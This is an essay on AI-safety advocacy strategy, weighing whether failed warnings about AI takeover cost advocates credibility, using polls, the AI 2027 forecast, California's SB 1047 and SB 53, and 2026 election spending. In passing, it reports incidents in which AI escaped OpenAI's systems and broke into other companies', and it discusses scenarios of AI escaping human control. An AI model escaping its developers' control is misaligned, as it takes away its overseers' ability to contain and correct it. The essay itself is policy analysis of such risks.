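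People can see AI progress, as they can see warming, but an AI takeover, like a nuclear war, may come without any earlier event that partly confirms the warnings. If the comparison holds, concern about AI will probably rise and fall with events such as the escapes from OpenAI, and a failed prediction will matter most if its date passes during a quiet period.

### The cases nobody remembers

All four cases are here because people remember them, so they are a poor sample of failed alarms. By contrast, few people outside public health have heard of the Russian flu of 1977. American officials expected outbreaks through 1978 and into 1979, held three expert meetings and asked Congress for money, but the virus was mild. The episode damaged nobody's career the way swine flu had damaged Sencer's. If most false alarms end like this, the famous ones make a typical mistake look much more damaging than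 it is.

The same problem affects recoveries. Newspapers covered Sencer's dismissal far more prominently than his later work, so someone who relied on headlines would conclude that he never recovered. Some failures also leave little public record, because a small organisation that loses its funders after a bad prediction may close without any official inquiry. The cases therefore show a range of possible outcomes, but they can't supply an average or a reliable value for R.

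They do suggest that R differs greatly between a person and a cause. At equal stakes, the break-even probability is 50% if a false alarm would permanently end an official's influence, but about 9% if the cause would lose only a tenth of its support. Officials therefore have a good reason for the reluctance to warn that Caviola and colleagues found.

After a failed alarm, the Washington group would probably be in a position closer to Sencer's than to that of the CDC, the agency he ran. The CDC recovered, but it had laboratories, a legal duty to track disease and a budget from Congress, and it could replace Sencer with a respected colleague. The group has little apart from its name and contacts.

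## How AI warnings have fared from 2019 to 2026

AI safety advocates also have a short record of warnings. Since 2019 they have raised several alarms that critics later called false, and pollsters have asked Americans about AI often enough to show roughly how the public reacted. But the best-known alarm was about 2027, which has not yet begun.

### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-generating model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Headlines said OpenAI thought the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2's stories were often incoherent within a page, so the episode became a standard joke. Critics still cite it as an early false alarm about the end of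 the world, although OpenAI had warned only about misuse.

The joke did OpenAI little visible harm. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that releasing models gradually gives people and institutions time to adjust, which was also the reasoning behind the staged release of GPT-2. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* credits this approach with helping policymakers grasp how fast AI was improving. The 2019 warning may have been easy to forgive because it inconvenienced almost nobody except a few researchers, who waited nine months for a model.

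In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, went further and published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No company stopped. Neither the letter nor the one-sentence statement on extinction that many AI scientists and company heads signed that May gave a date for a catastrophe, but the letter did name a period and a threshold. No catastrophe happened during the six months, or afterward as companies trained much stronger models. A reader who had taken the letter to mean that anything beyond GPT-4 was deadly could conclude that it had been wrong.

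At first, many people shared the fear. In a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In Britain, where YouGov (2023) had been asking about threats to human survival for six years, the share who saw AI as a top threat rose by ten points that year.

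Americans then became less worried about extinction from AI. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question in November, 43% were concerned. By the start of December 2024, the figure was 36%, MarketingProfs reported. The last survey had only 1,110 respondents, but sampling error would not usually produce a ten-point fall from the earlier 46%.

Broader unease about AI persisted even as fewer people worried about extinction. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 51% a year later. A mild cry-wolf effect would reduce worry about extinction but not about AI in general, and so would a drop in news coverage of extinction.

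### The charge of crying wolf

At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world. The columnist Kevin Roose, who moderated the panel, said safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

A writer who supports the safety movement then looked for a specific prediction of catastrophe that had proved wrong. Several published accusations of raising false alarms cited no such prediction, and a public appeal on Twitter produced none that met the writer's admittedly high standard. Critics often accuse the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton of raising false alarms, but he said in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proved wrong before 2043.

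The search was limited because fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, and the writer's followers mostly agreed with the writer. People can also easily avoid failed predictions by not giving dates, as Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly done. The writer accepted that people have every right to distrust a warning that its author can postpone forever, and proposed a deadline of ten years at most. If AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged by then, it will be fair, in the writer's view, to say that the movement cried wolf.

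The search did turn up some regulatory thresholds that were far too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations as possible threats to human existence if seriously misaligned. It wanted developers to stop work on, or withdraw, any such model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already trained Llama 2 with more than 10²³ operations and let anyone download it.

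The writer insisted that proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, just as a city that requires fire exits is not forecasting a fire. That is true, but legislators may miss the distinction. A legislator who is told that models above a certain size need emergency controls, and whose staff then spend a year drafting letters with such a model, will probably remember the limit as a false alarm. A conditional demand can therefore damage the Washington group's credibility even if it never mentions a date, so it needs a trigger that ordinary, harmless products will not set off.

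### *AI 2027* and the verdict of August 2025

*AI 2027* gave critics the dates they had lacked. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarised it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one ending in which people slow down and another in which they race on. They said their goal was accuracy, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

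Vice President JD Vance soon read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Four months after it appeared, many people decided that events had already disproved it.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the launch went badly. The system for choosing between models was faulty, usage limits were tight, and users disliked the model's personality. The name also raised expectations, because earlier jumps in the number had meant a much bigger model, while GPT-5 was a refinement. Transformer reported that most people concluded AI was close to its limits, and predicted that policymakers would now see preparing for transformative AI as less urgent. Yet GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Advocates had no control over the product name that helped change the public mood.

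Within days, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, he welcomed the close competition among five American companies, none of which had gained a monopoly. He also said that AI models could not set their own objectives and that people still had to prompt them and check their work. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, reports that Sacks thought the doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave every rival behind, whereas the leading models were scoring about the same. Sacks called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

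Sacks had some evidence against a single company pulling away early. But *AI 2027* had put the takeoff in 2027, so he was declaring the forecast wrong more than a year before it was due. It had also described the agents of 2025 as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, which is close to what he was describing. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", but the headlines were about the first half of his message.

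This is the most prominent sign that the warnings had lost credibility in Washington, but it's hard to say how much. Sacks already favoured light regulation and may never have believed the warnings. An official who had taken them seriously and then publicly changed his mind would be much better evidence.

The forecasters drew a second round of bad publicity by being honest about changing their dates. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", a story the *Irish Examiner* ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. He had mainly revised his estimate of when AI would be able to code autonomously and speed up its own development. *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a summary of the same story, quotes the risk specialist Malcolm Murray, who said many others had also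 moved their dates later. It also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had dismissed the scenario's conclusions as science fiction. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but newspaper readers could see it as a retreat.

### How accurate was it?

The AI 2027 team had filled its scenario with smaller predictions that anyone could check, as Rode and Fischbeck advise climate forecasters to do. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace across the categories tracked. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

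The results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion, but its value reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory the team said their model implied, and at 0.66 times the pace of the one they had originally published, which contained an error. Averaging the predictions individually, instead of by category, gave 75%, though the team thought this a worse guide.

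At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they added a note that, based on newer data, the pace was about 75%. By the same simple arithmetic, superintelligence would then arrive around the end of 2028, a year later than in the scenario.

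Forecasters grading their own work have some reason to be generous. In October 2026, Todd scored several groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months and called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate. His check was only partly independent, because he took his figure for the overall pace, 70–90% of the scenario's, from the AI Futures Project's own August update. He also found that the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

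Superforecasters, like the general public, underestimated AI the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated the pace of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd also underestimated progress. He had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

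Todd's comparison is limited because he chose which forecasts to include, and several concern mathematics and revenue, where AI did unusually well. He agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic growth. The scores also don't test the claim that matters most to the Washington group, that advanced AI could escape human control and take over, and a forecaster who was right about revenue could still be wrong about that.

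Still, the scores show that a missed deadline can be a poor measure of a forecaster. Suppose one adviser predicts an event in two years, another predicts it in ten, and it happens in three. The first adviser missed the deadline but was much more useful, and a committee that only asks whether the event came on time will wrongly discount that adviser. *AI 2027* could answer complaints about missed deadlines with figures because it made so many checkable predictions, while most earlier warnings could not.

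### When the companies asked to slow down

Over a single weekend in September 2026, four leading American AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google) themselves endorsed a possible pause, after Amodei's essay on slowing AI and several hacking incidents involving AI. Stock markets dipped the following Monday. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman said "pacing" did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it otherwise could be. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

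The public was receptive. That week, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a *Politico* poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, roughly what Altman was proposing.

Yet hopes for quick action faded within days. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, blamed a lack of trust in the people giving the warning. Anthropic was warning that AI might destroy humanity while preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $2 trillion. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could preserve their lead, and Sacks and other officials had repeatedly dismissed calls for regulation as big companies trying to write rules that suited them. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei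 was surely sincere but noted that his proposals would also benefit Anthropic.

The distrust extended to independent safety organisations. Many of them employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use the companies' models for free and take money from funders concerned about human extinction. Critics listed so many ties between Anthropic and METR that rival companies would be unlikely to accept METR as a neutral inspector.

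Olson's main reasons do not include a failed prediction. The closest is a complaint that some safety research lacks substance and focuses too much on the odds of the world ending. An audience can doubt a warning because the speaker has been wrong before or because the speaker stands to gain from being believed, and the break-even formula covers only the first reason. Time and accurate forecasts may do little to reduce the second kind of doubt. Olson's article is one journalist's account, written three days after Amodei's essay. But if it is right, the Washington group might gain more in 2027 from publishing its list of donors and declining favours from AI companies than from softening its forecast.

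### Did public concern fall after August 2025?

If most Americans had agreed with Sacks, polls taken after he spoke should show less worry about AI than earlier ones. Worry had been growing until then. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 47% of Americans expected AI to affect society negatively, up from 34% the previous December. The share concerned about extinction also recovered over the spring, from 37% to 43%. *AI 2027* came out between the two extinction polls, but few Americans would have read it, and there was a lot of other AI news in the same period.

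Four pollsters each asked a question of their own both before and after August 2025. YouGov (2026) repeated its question about society the following spring, and Pew Research Center repeated one about excitement and concern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares yearly surveys on whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University asked about harm in people's daily lives, in a poll reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

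| Pollster and answer | Before August 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | 47% (June 2025) | 46% (April 2026) |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |

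Two of the figures barely moved and two rose substantially. Each YouGov survey had about 1,100 respondents, so sampling error could hide a fall of up to roughly seven points. Pew's samples are larger, and its result almost rules out a fall. The general public therefore does not seem to have become much less worried over the following year.

There may still have been a brief dip, because most of these surveys took place seven months or more after Sacks's post. The little evidence from the intervening months suggests there wasn't one. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a share that had not changed significantly since September 2025. The trend also depends on the question asked. Gallup's figure fell from 40% in 2023 and then recovered, while Pew's hardly moved after 2023. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their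 jobs?* warns that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare.

By September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 73% can't be compared with YouGov's earlier 43% because the two polls asked different questions.

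Answers to YouGov's own question split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about extinction from AI rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Unless moderates became much less worried, more Americans now fear extinction from AI than in spring 2023, when the pause letter was published. The split seems to be recent. In mid-August 2025, a week after Sacks's post, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

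The questions differ, but together they suggest that the warnings have gained support mainly in one party. That is a problem for a group that needs votes from both, even if average support rises.

Public worry is also a poor measure of whether people believe safety advocates, because much of it is about jobs. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Someone who has never heard of *AI 2027* can hold that view. Even people who accept the warning about extinction may not act on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The polls can rule out a large public backlash against worrying about AI, but they can't show whether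 a senator would take the Washington group's call.

### Time or new evidence?

Advocates got a better hearing in September 2026 than in August 2025, but thirteen months is a short time for lost credibility to recover. If the loss halves every five years, as in the simple model's example, advocates would have regained only about 14% of the lost credibility by then.

New evidence explains the change better. During those months AI solved long-standing mathematical problems, earned its makers more than almost anyone had forecast, and broke out of OpenAI's systems and into other companies'. The forecasts of people who had warned about such things had begun to look reasonable, so they did not need anyone to forget what they had predicted. Journalists had also kept listening. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project gave Axios an early look at a new essay proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040,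 and Axios introduced the group as the one that wrote the scenario Vance had read.

It is also possible that the warnings lost little credibility. Polls show no clear fall in public concern, and Sacks, whose statement is the main evidence of a loss, was still dismissing the case for regulation a year later. A few powerful sceptics may never have believed the warnings, and the public may never have stopped worrying.

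If new evidence restored the advocates' credibility in 2026, it did so because AI was advancing quickly. This offers the Washington group limited reassurance, because the group needs to know R, the credibility it would keep after a false alarm, in a world where AI comes late. If AI arrives in 2040, the years after a missed deadline may bring fewer events that restore trust, and the group would depend more on people's willingness to forget.

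Such a world could still contain some dramatic events. Suppose a false alarm destroys 60% of the group's credibility, and the group regains none of it through the passage of time alone. If an incident like OpenAI's restores all the lost credibility before the group next needs it in half of the worlds where AI comes late, the average loss is 30%. With equal stakes, and if silence achieves nothing when AI comes early, the probability of early AI needed to justify an alarm falls from 37.5% to about 23%. The one-half is a guess that can't be estimated from the history so far.

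This case counts against the general claim that AI advocates lose their audience for many years as soon as a forecast appears to fail. A rate of recovery can't be estimated from one case, and nobody can observe how September 2026 would have gone if *AI 2027* had carried a different title or had never appeared. The forecast also only appeared to fail, because Sacks and the newspapers judged it before its date. Its authors have not yet had to face Congress after a clear miss.

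### The forecast that comes due in 2028

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts in "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They estimated that AI was already speeding up its own development by an amount that came five months later in their original scenario. They also called for an urgent slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Nine days later, the defence news site Defense One covered the new forecasts in *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), stating in the headline that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

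This warning gives a date, and nobody can yet judge whether it was right. Its title doesn't mention that the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, or that the team is uncertain when more powerful AI will follow. A superhuman AI researcher might also work inside one company for months before outsiders could confirm that it existed. If governments or companies do slow down substantially, the forecast will no longer apply, but critics will probably forget that it depended on this condition.

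Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the alarm of 2023 to start looking silly by 2028. One group of forecasters named 2027 in April 2025, moved to later dates that winter, and returned to 2027 in November 2026. They think it about as likely as not that 2028 will begin without AI able to do all white-collar work. If it does, opponents will be able to quote all three forecasts.

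## Whether political capital lasts if it is not spent

Holding back in 2027 to save political capital for 2035 or 2040 makes sense only if that capital lasts or grows in the meantime. A group can lose influence without raising a false alarm if the senator who takes its calls retires, or the aide who understood its proposals leaves for a law firm. It can also gain influence over the same years if its junior staff rise to senior jobs in government.

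### Growth while a movement waits

If effective altruism keeps growing by the 10–25% a year that Taylor and MacAskill cite in Forethought's note, its resources will be 3.5 to 18 times as large in 2040 as in 2027. Delaney adds that many people in AI safety are still early in their careers and will have more influence if AI comes late.

Taylor and MacAskill suggest using a lower growth rate to account for the risk that the movement fizzles out, and the reduction may need to be large. If a movement grows 10% a year but has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, its expected size in 2040 is 88% of its size in 2027. With 25% growth and the same risk, its expected size in 2040 is 4.6 times its 2027 size, but it has a three-in-four chance of having collapsed by then.

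Much of the AI safety community's wealth comes from investments in AI companies, and Taylor and MacAskill think a slump that cuts the value of those companies is more likely if timelines are long. Donors who hold such shares could therefore lose money they were saving for long timelines.

Safety advocates may lose access to decision-makers even if their resources grow. Many safety researchers now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them. Taylor and MacAskill expect the influence this gives them to fall if advanced AI comes late, partly because a government may then run the leading project. They think its decision-makers would be harder to reach than company leaders are today, even though advocates would have had years to build political connections.

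Cook guesses that influence halves every 2.8 years, a loss of about 22% a year. If influence is otherwise proportional to resources, even growing resources by 25% a year would not quite offset that loss, and with 10% growth only about a seventh of the influence would be left in 2040. But Cook was estimating influence over AI companies, and influence over Congress may fade more slowly.

### What political scientists have found about timing

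The political scientist Paul Light interviewed 126 White House staff members from the Kennedy to the Carter administrations for *The President's Agenda* (1982). He found that presidents lose influence over Congress during their terms, even as they get better at using it. Congress eventually passed 72% of the proposals that new presidents sent it in their first three months, but only 39% of those from the next three months and 25% of those from the three after that. Some of this decline may occur because presidents probably start with their most popular and best-prepared proposals. Much of an advocacy group's influence depends on politicians, whose time in office is also limited.

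Public attention also fades. In a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". People discover a problem with alarm and are eager to solve it. They then realise how much a solution would cost, and gradually lose interest as another problem takes its place. Downs argued from examples, such as the space programme and the environment, and did not measure how long the stages last. He also pointed out that agencies and programmes created at the height of interest usually survive its decline, and that the problem tends to get more attention afterwards than it did before the public discovered it.

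John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why advocates might work for years without visible results. Kingdon conducted 247 interviews over four years with people involved in American health and transport policy, and studied 23 cases. He found that major changes tend to happen when officials recognise a problem, have a workable proposal and face favourable politics at the same time. He called this a policy window, a short period in which a previously blocked policy can pass. The window closes when officials act or fail to agree, or when the people who opened it leave office.

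Advocates can rarely open a policy window, and nobody has time to write a good law from scratch once one opens. Kingdon found that advocates prepare by "softening up" officials and colleagues with papers, hearings and bills that have little chance of passing. On this view, a failed bill may help a later one pass. However, the theory explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because people often recognise a window only after a law has passed.

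### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers a test. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the bill that Nate Soares thought too timid. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size, regardless of use, and could give the public a false sense of security.

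Newsom also promised to work with experts on a better approach. The experts he chose included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised the bill. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. Large developers must now publish their safety plans, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who disclose serious dangers.

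The defeat did not exhaust Wiener's influence, since the same governor signed his next bill, SB 53. It may even have helped, because Newsom set up the expert group alongside the veto, and the group's report gave SB 53 support that SB 1047 had lacked. SB 53 also reused parts of SB 1047, including its protection for whistleblowers and its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

California's SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no new liability for disasters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often jokes that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, says only that the joke is "less true" since the law passed. One of the drafters of the earlier bill, SB 1047, thought a weaker version might have survived in 2024. If so, asking for more delayed incident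 reporting in California by a year. But SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 look moderate, in which case the delay was worthwhile. The history is consistent with both explanations, but it shows that a prominent defeat doesn't have to keep legislators from returning to a subject for a decade.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026. San Francisco would probably have elected another Democrat otherwise, but Congress now has a member who has written two AI safety bills.

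### The opposition that formed

A month before Newsom signed SB 53, technology investors launched a political network called Leading the Future, with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of the largest donors. Andreessen Horowitz, the two investors' firm, had campaigned against SB 1047, so that bill may have helped convince them that they needed a permanent political operation. If it did, the 2024 push for the bill contributed to the organized opposition that emerged a year later.

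In November 2025 David Sacks gave opponents of AI safety advocacy a story about its funding when he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion from a few rich donors to manufacture public distrust of AI (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced funding for hundreds of groups to a small circle around effective altruism. He also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

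Open Philanthropy, the largest funder on Weiss-Blatt's list, replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognised. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about. His point is a good answer to the claim that donors created the public's distrust, but it does not rebut the charge that a few donors pay for much of the movement. That charge will be easier to repeat if the movement grows by raising more from the same people.

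Sacks kept making this accusation after he left his government post. In August 2026 he said a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices known for long queues, and accused Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replied that many of the rules he favours exempt smaller companies. The next month, Sacks suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had set off new calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The Washington group can't count on opponents going quiet when they leave office.

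People who wanted stricter rules also organised. Public First, a rival network with large donations from Anthropic, started a few months after Leading the Future. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

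| Network | Who paid | What it wanted | Record in the 2026 general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and staff | Binding safety rules for leading AI companies | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
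| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money a political liability | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Trackers disagree on total spending. Stan cites $79 million across 68 seats, while Gage counts $72.3 million. On Gage's figures, groups favouring stricter rules outspent the industry, accounting for $44.4 million of the total.

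Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that nobody can easily separate the effect of the money from the effect of the wave, so these results are less decisive than they look. Public First's losses among Republicans matter more, because it needs votes from both parties. The network had spent money building support in each, but after the election it had far more allies among Democrats than among Republicans.

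Political money may also lose its power once opponents test it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry took credit for removing Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, then spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate in 2026 and lost. White argues that much of such a group's leverage comes from legislators' fear that it can end their careers. The group can maintain that fear without spending money until somebody defies it and wins. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028, so its influence could recover.

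### What became possible in late 2026

The election gave AI safety advocates an opportunity they had done little to create. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more of them cited corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when another poll asked people for their single most important issue, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres. Much of the public anger was local. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

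The morning after the 2026 midterms, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Based on early results, Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump could still veto the law, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House. Hashim thinks the defeat could make Trump more willing to sign, but this is a guess, because Trump is unpredictable.

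If Light's pattern holds for a new majority in Congress as well as for new presidents, the best months will come early. A group that spent 2026 drafting legal text could hand it to a committee in January. A group that had only protected its reputation would still have to write the text, and members might be busy with the 2028 campaign by the time it finished.

Britain has a window with a known closing date. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that the prime minister would use Britain's year at the head of the G20 group of large economies, 2027, to broker an agreement on AI. On 30 November Burnham gave the idea a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

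- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

No country has yet agreed to it. The obstacles are American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Burnham also wants international agreement before a dedicated British law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, Britain could end 2027 with neither an international agreement nor a dedicated law.

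The alarm of 2023 contributed a good deal to the compact. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute that year, when warnings about extinction were in the news. The institute survived a change of governing party and the fall in public fear that followed. In November 2026 it briefed Burnham on the growing risks, and it will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. This fits the pattern Downs described, in which institutions created while the public is concerned keep working after people lose interest.

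### Is it easier to switch in one direction?

Recent events partly support Delaney's claim that people can switch from short-timeline to long-timeline work more easily than the other way around. Wiener needed only a year to replace an ambitious bill with a modest one, and Public First built a national campaign in about the same time.

Delaney's exception for work that takes many years in sequence covers much of what an advocacy group has. Wiener first won local office in San Francisco in 2010 and reached Congress 16 years later. No donor could have produced a legislator with that record in the summer of 2026. Similarly, if the Washington group starts an eight-year programme to train congressional staff in 2027, the first people finish in 2035. If it works only on short timelines until 2030 and starts the programme then, they finish in 2038, and extra money will not recover the three years.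 Taylor and MacAskill likewise warn that long-timeline work can't always be postponed without loss.

Switching from a short-timeline campaign to a long-timeline one is also harder if the first has made enemies. Leading the Future calls itself a "multi-cycle effort", and its donors will not disband because the Washington group decides AI is further off than it thought. Delaney's rule is therefore as doubtful for relationships as for public alarms. A group that mostly prepares for early AI should still keep a small training programme running continuously.

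### What keeps, what lapses and what grows with use

Laws and public agencies last longest, because officials enforce the laws and run the agencies whether or not people are still worried about the original problem. Expertise lasts for some years, though draft laws need revision as the technology changes. Access to particular politicians ends when they leave office or lose their majority, and public attention can fade within months.

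Working relationships with legislators can grow stronger with use, depending on what advocates ask for. A senator who sponsors a popular bill gains publicity and a staff that knows the subject, so she has reasons to sponsor another. If a bill loses her votes or donors, the advocates have used up a favour. Wiener's two bills are the best evidence here that these relationships can grow, but they are one case, and sponsors who gave up after a defeat are harder to find than those who tried again.

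If the Washington group held back in 2027, it would mostly be protecting its access, which lapses. It would do better to use that access while the new Congress is receptive, preferably to push for something that lasts, such as an agency with the power to inspect AI companies.

Turnover also reduces the damage from a false alarm, because the people who remember it leave along with those who remember the group fondly. If newcomers who never heard the alarm hold half the relevant offices when the group next needs Congress, the group's average loss of credibility is halved, even if those who heard it never forgive the group. Opponents can undo some of this by telling the newcomers what the group predicted, and Leading the Future has the money to do so.

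## Which mistake is worse, acting too early or too late

Suppose Congress halts advanced AI development in 2027, but AI would not have become dangerous until 2040. New medicines come late and investors lose money. If Congress instead waits, and AI escapes human control in 2028, everyone may die. Katja Grace thinks this difference should settle most arguments about timing. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she complains that worrying about over-regulation is now seen as the sophisticated position. She considers the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little, and expects that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down by accident.

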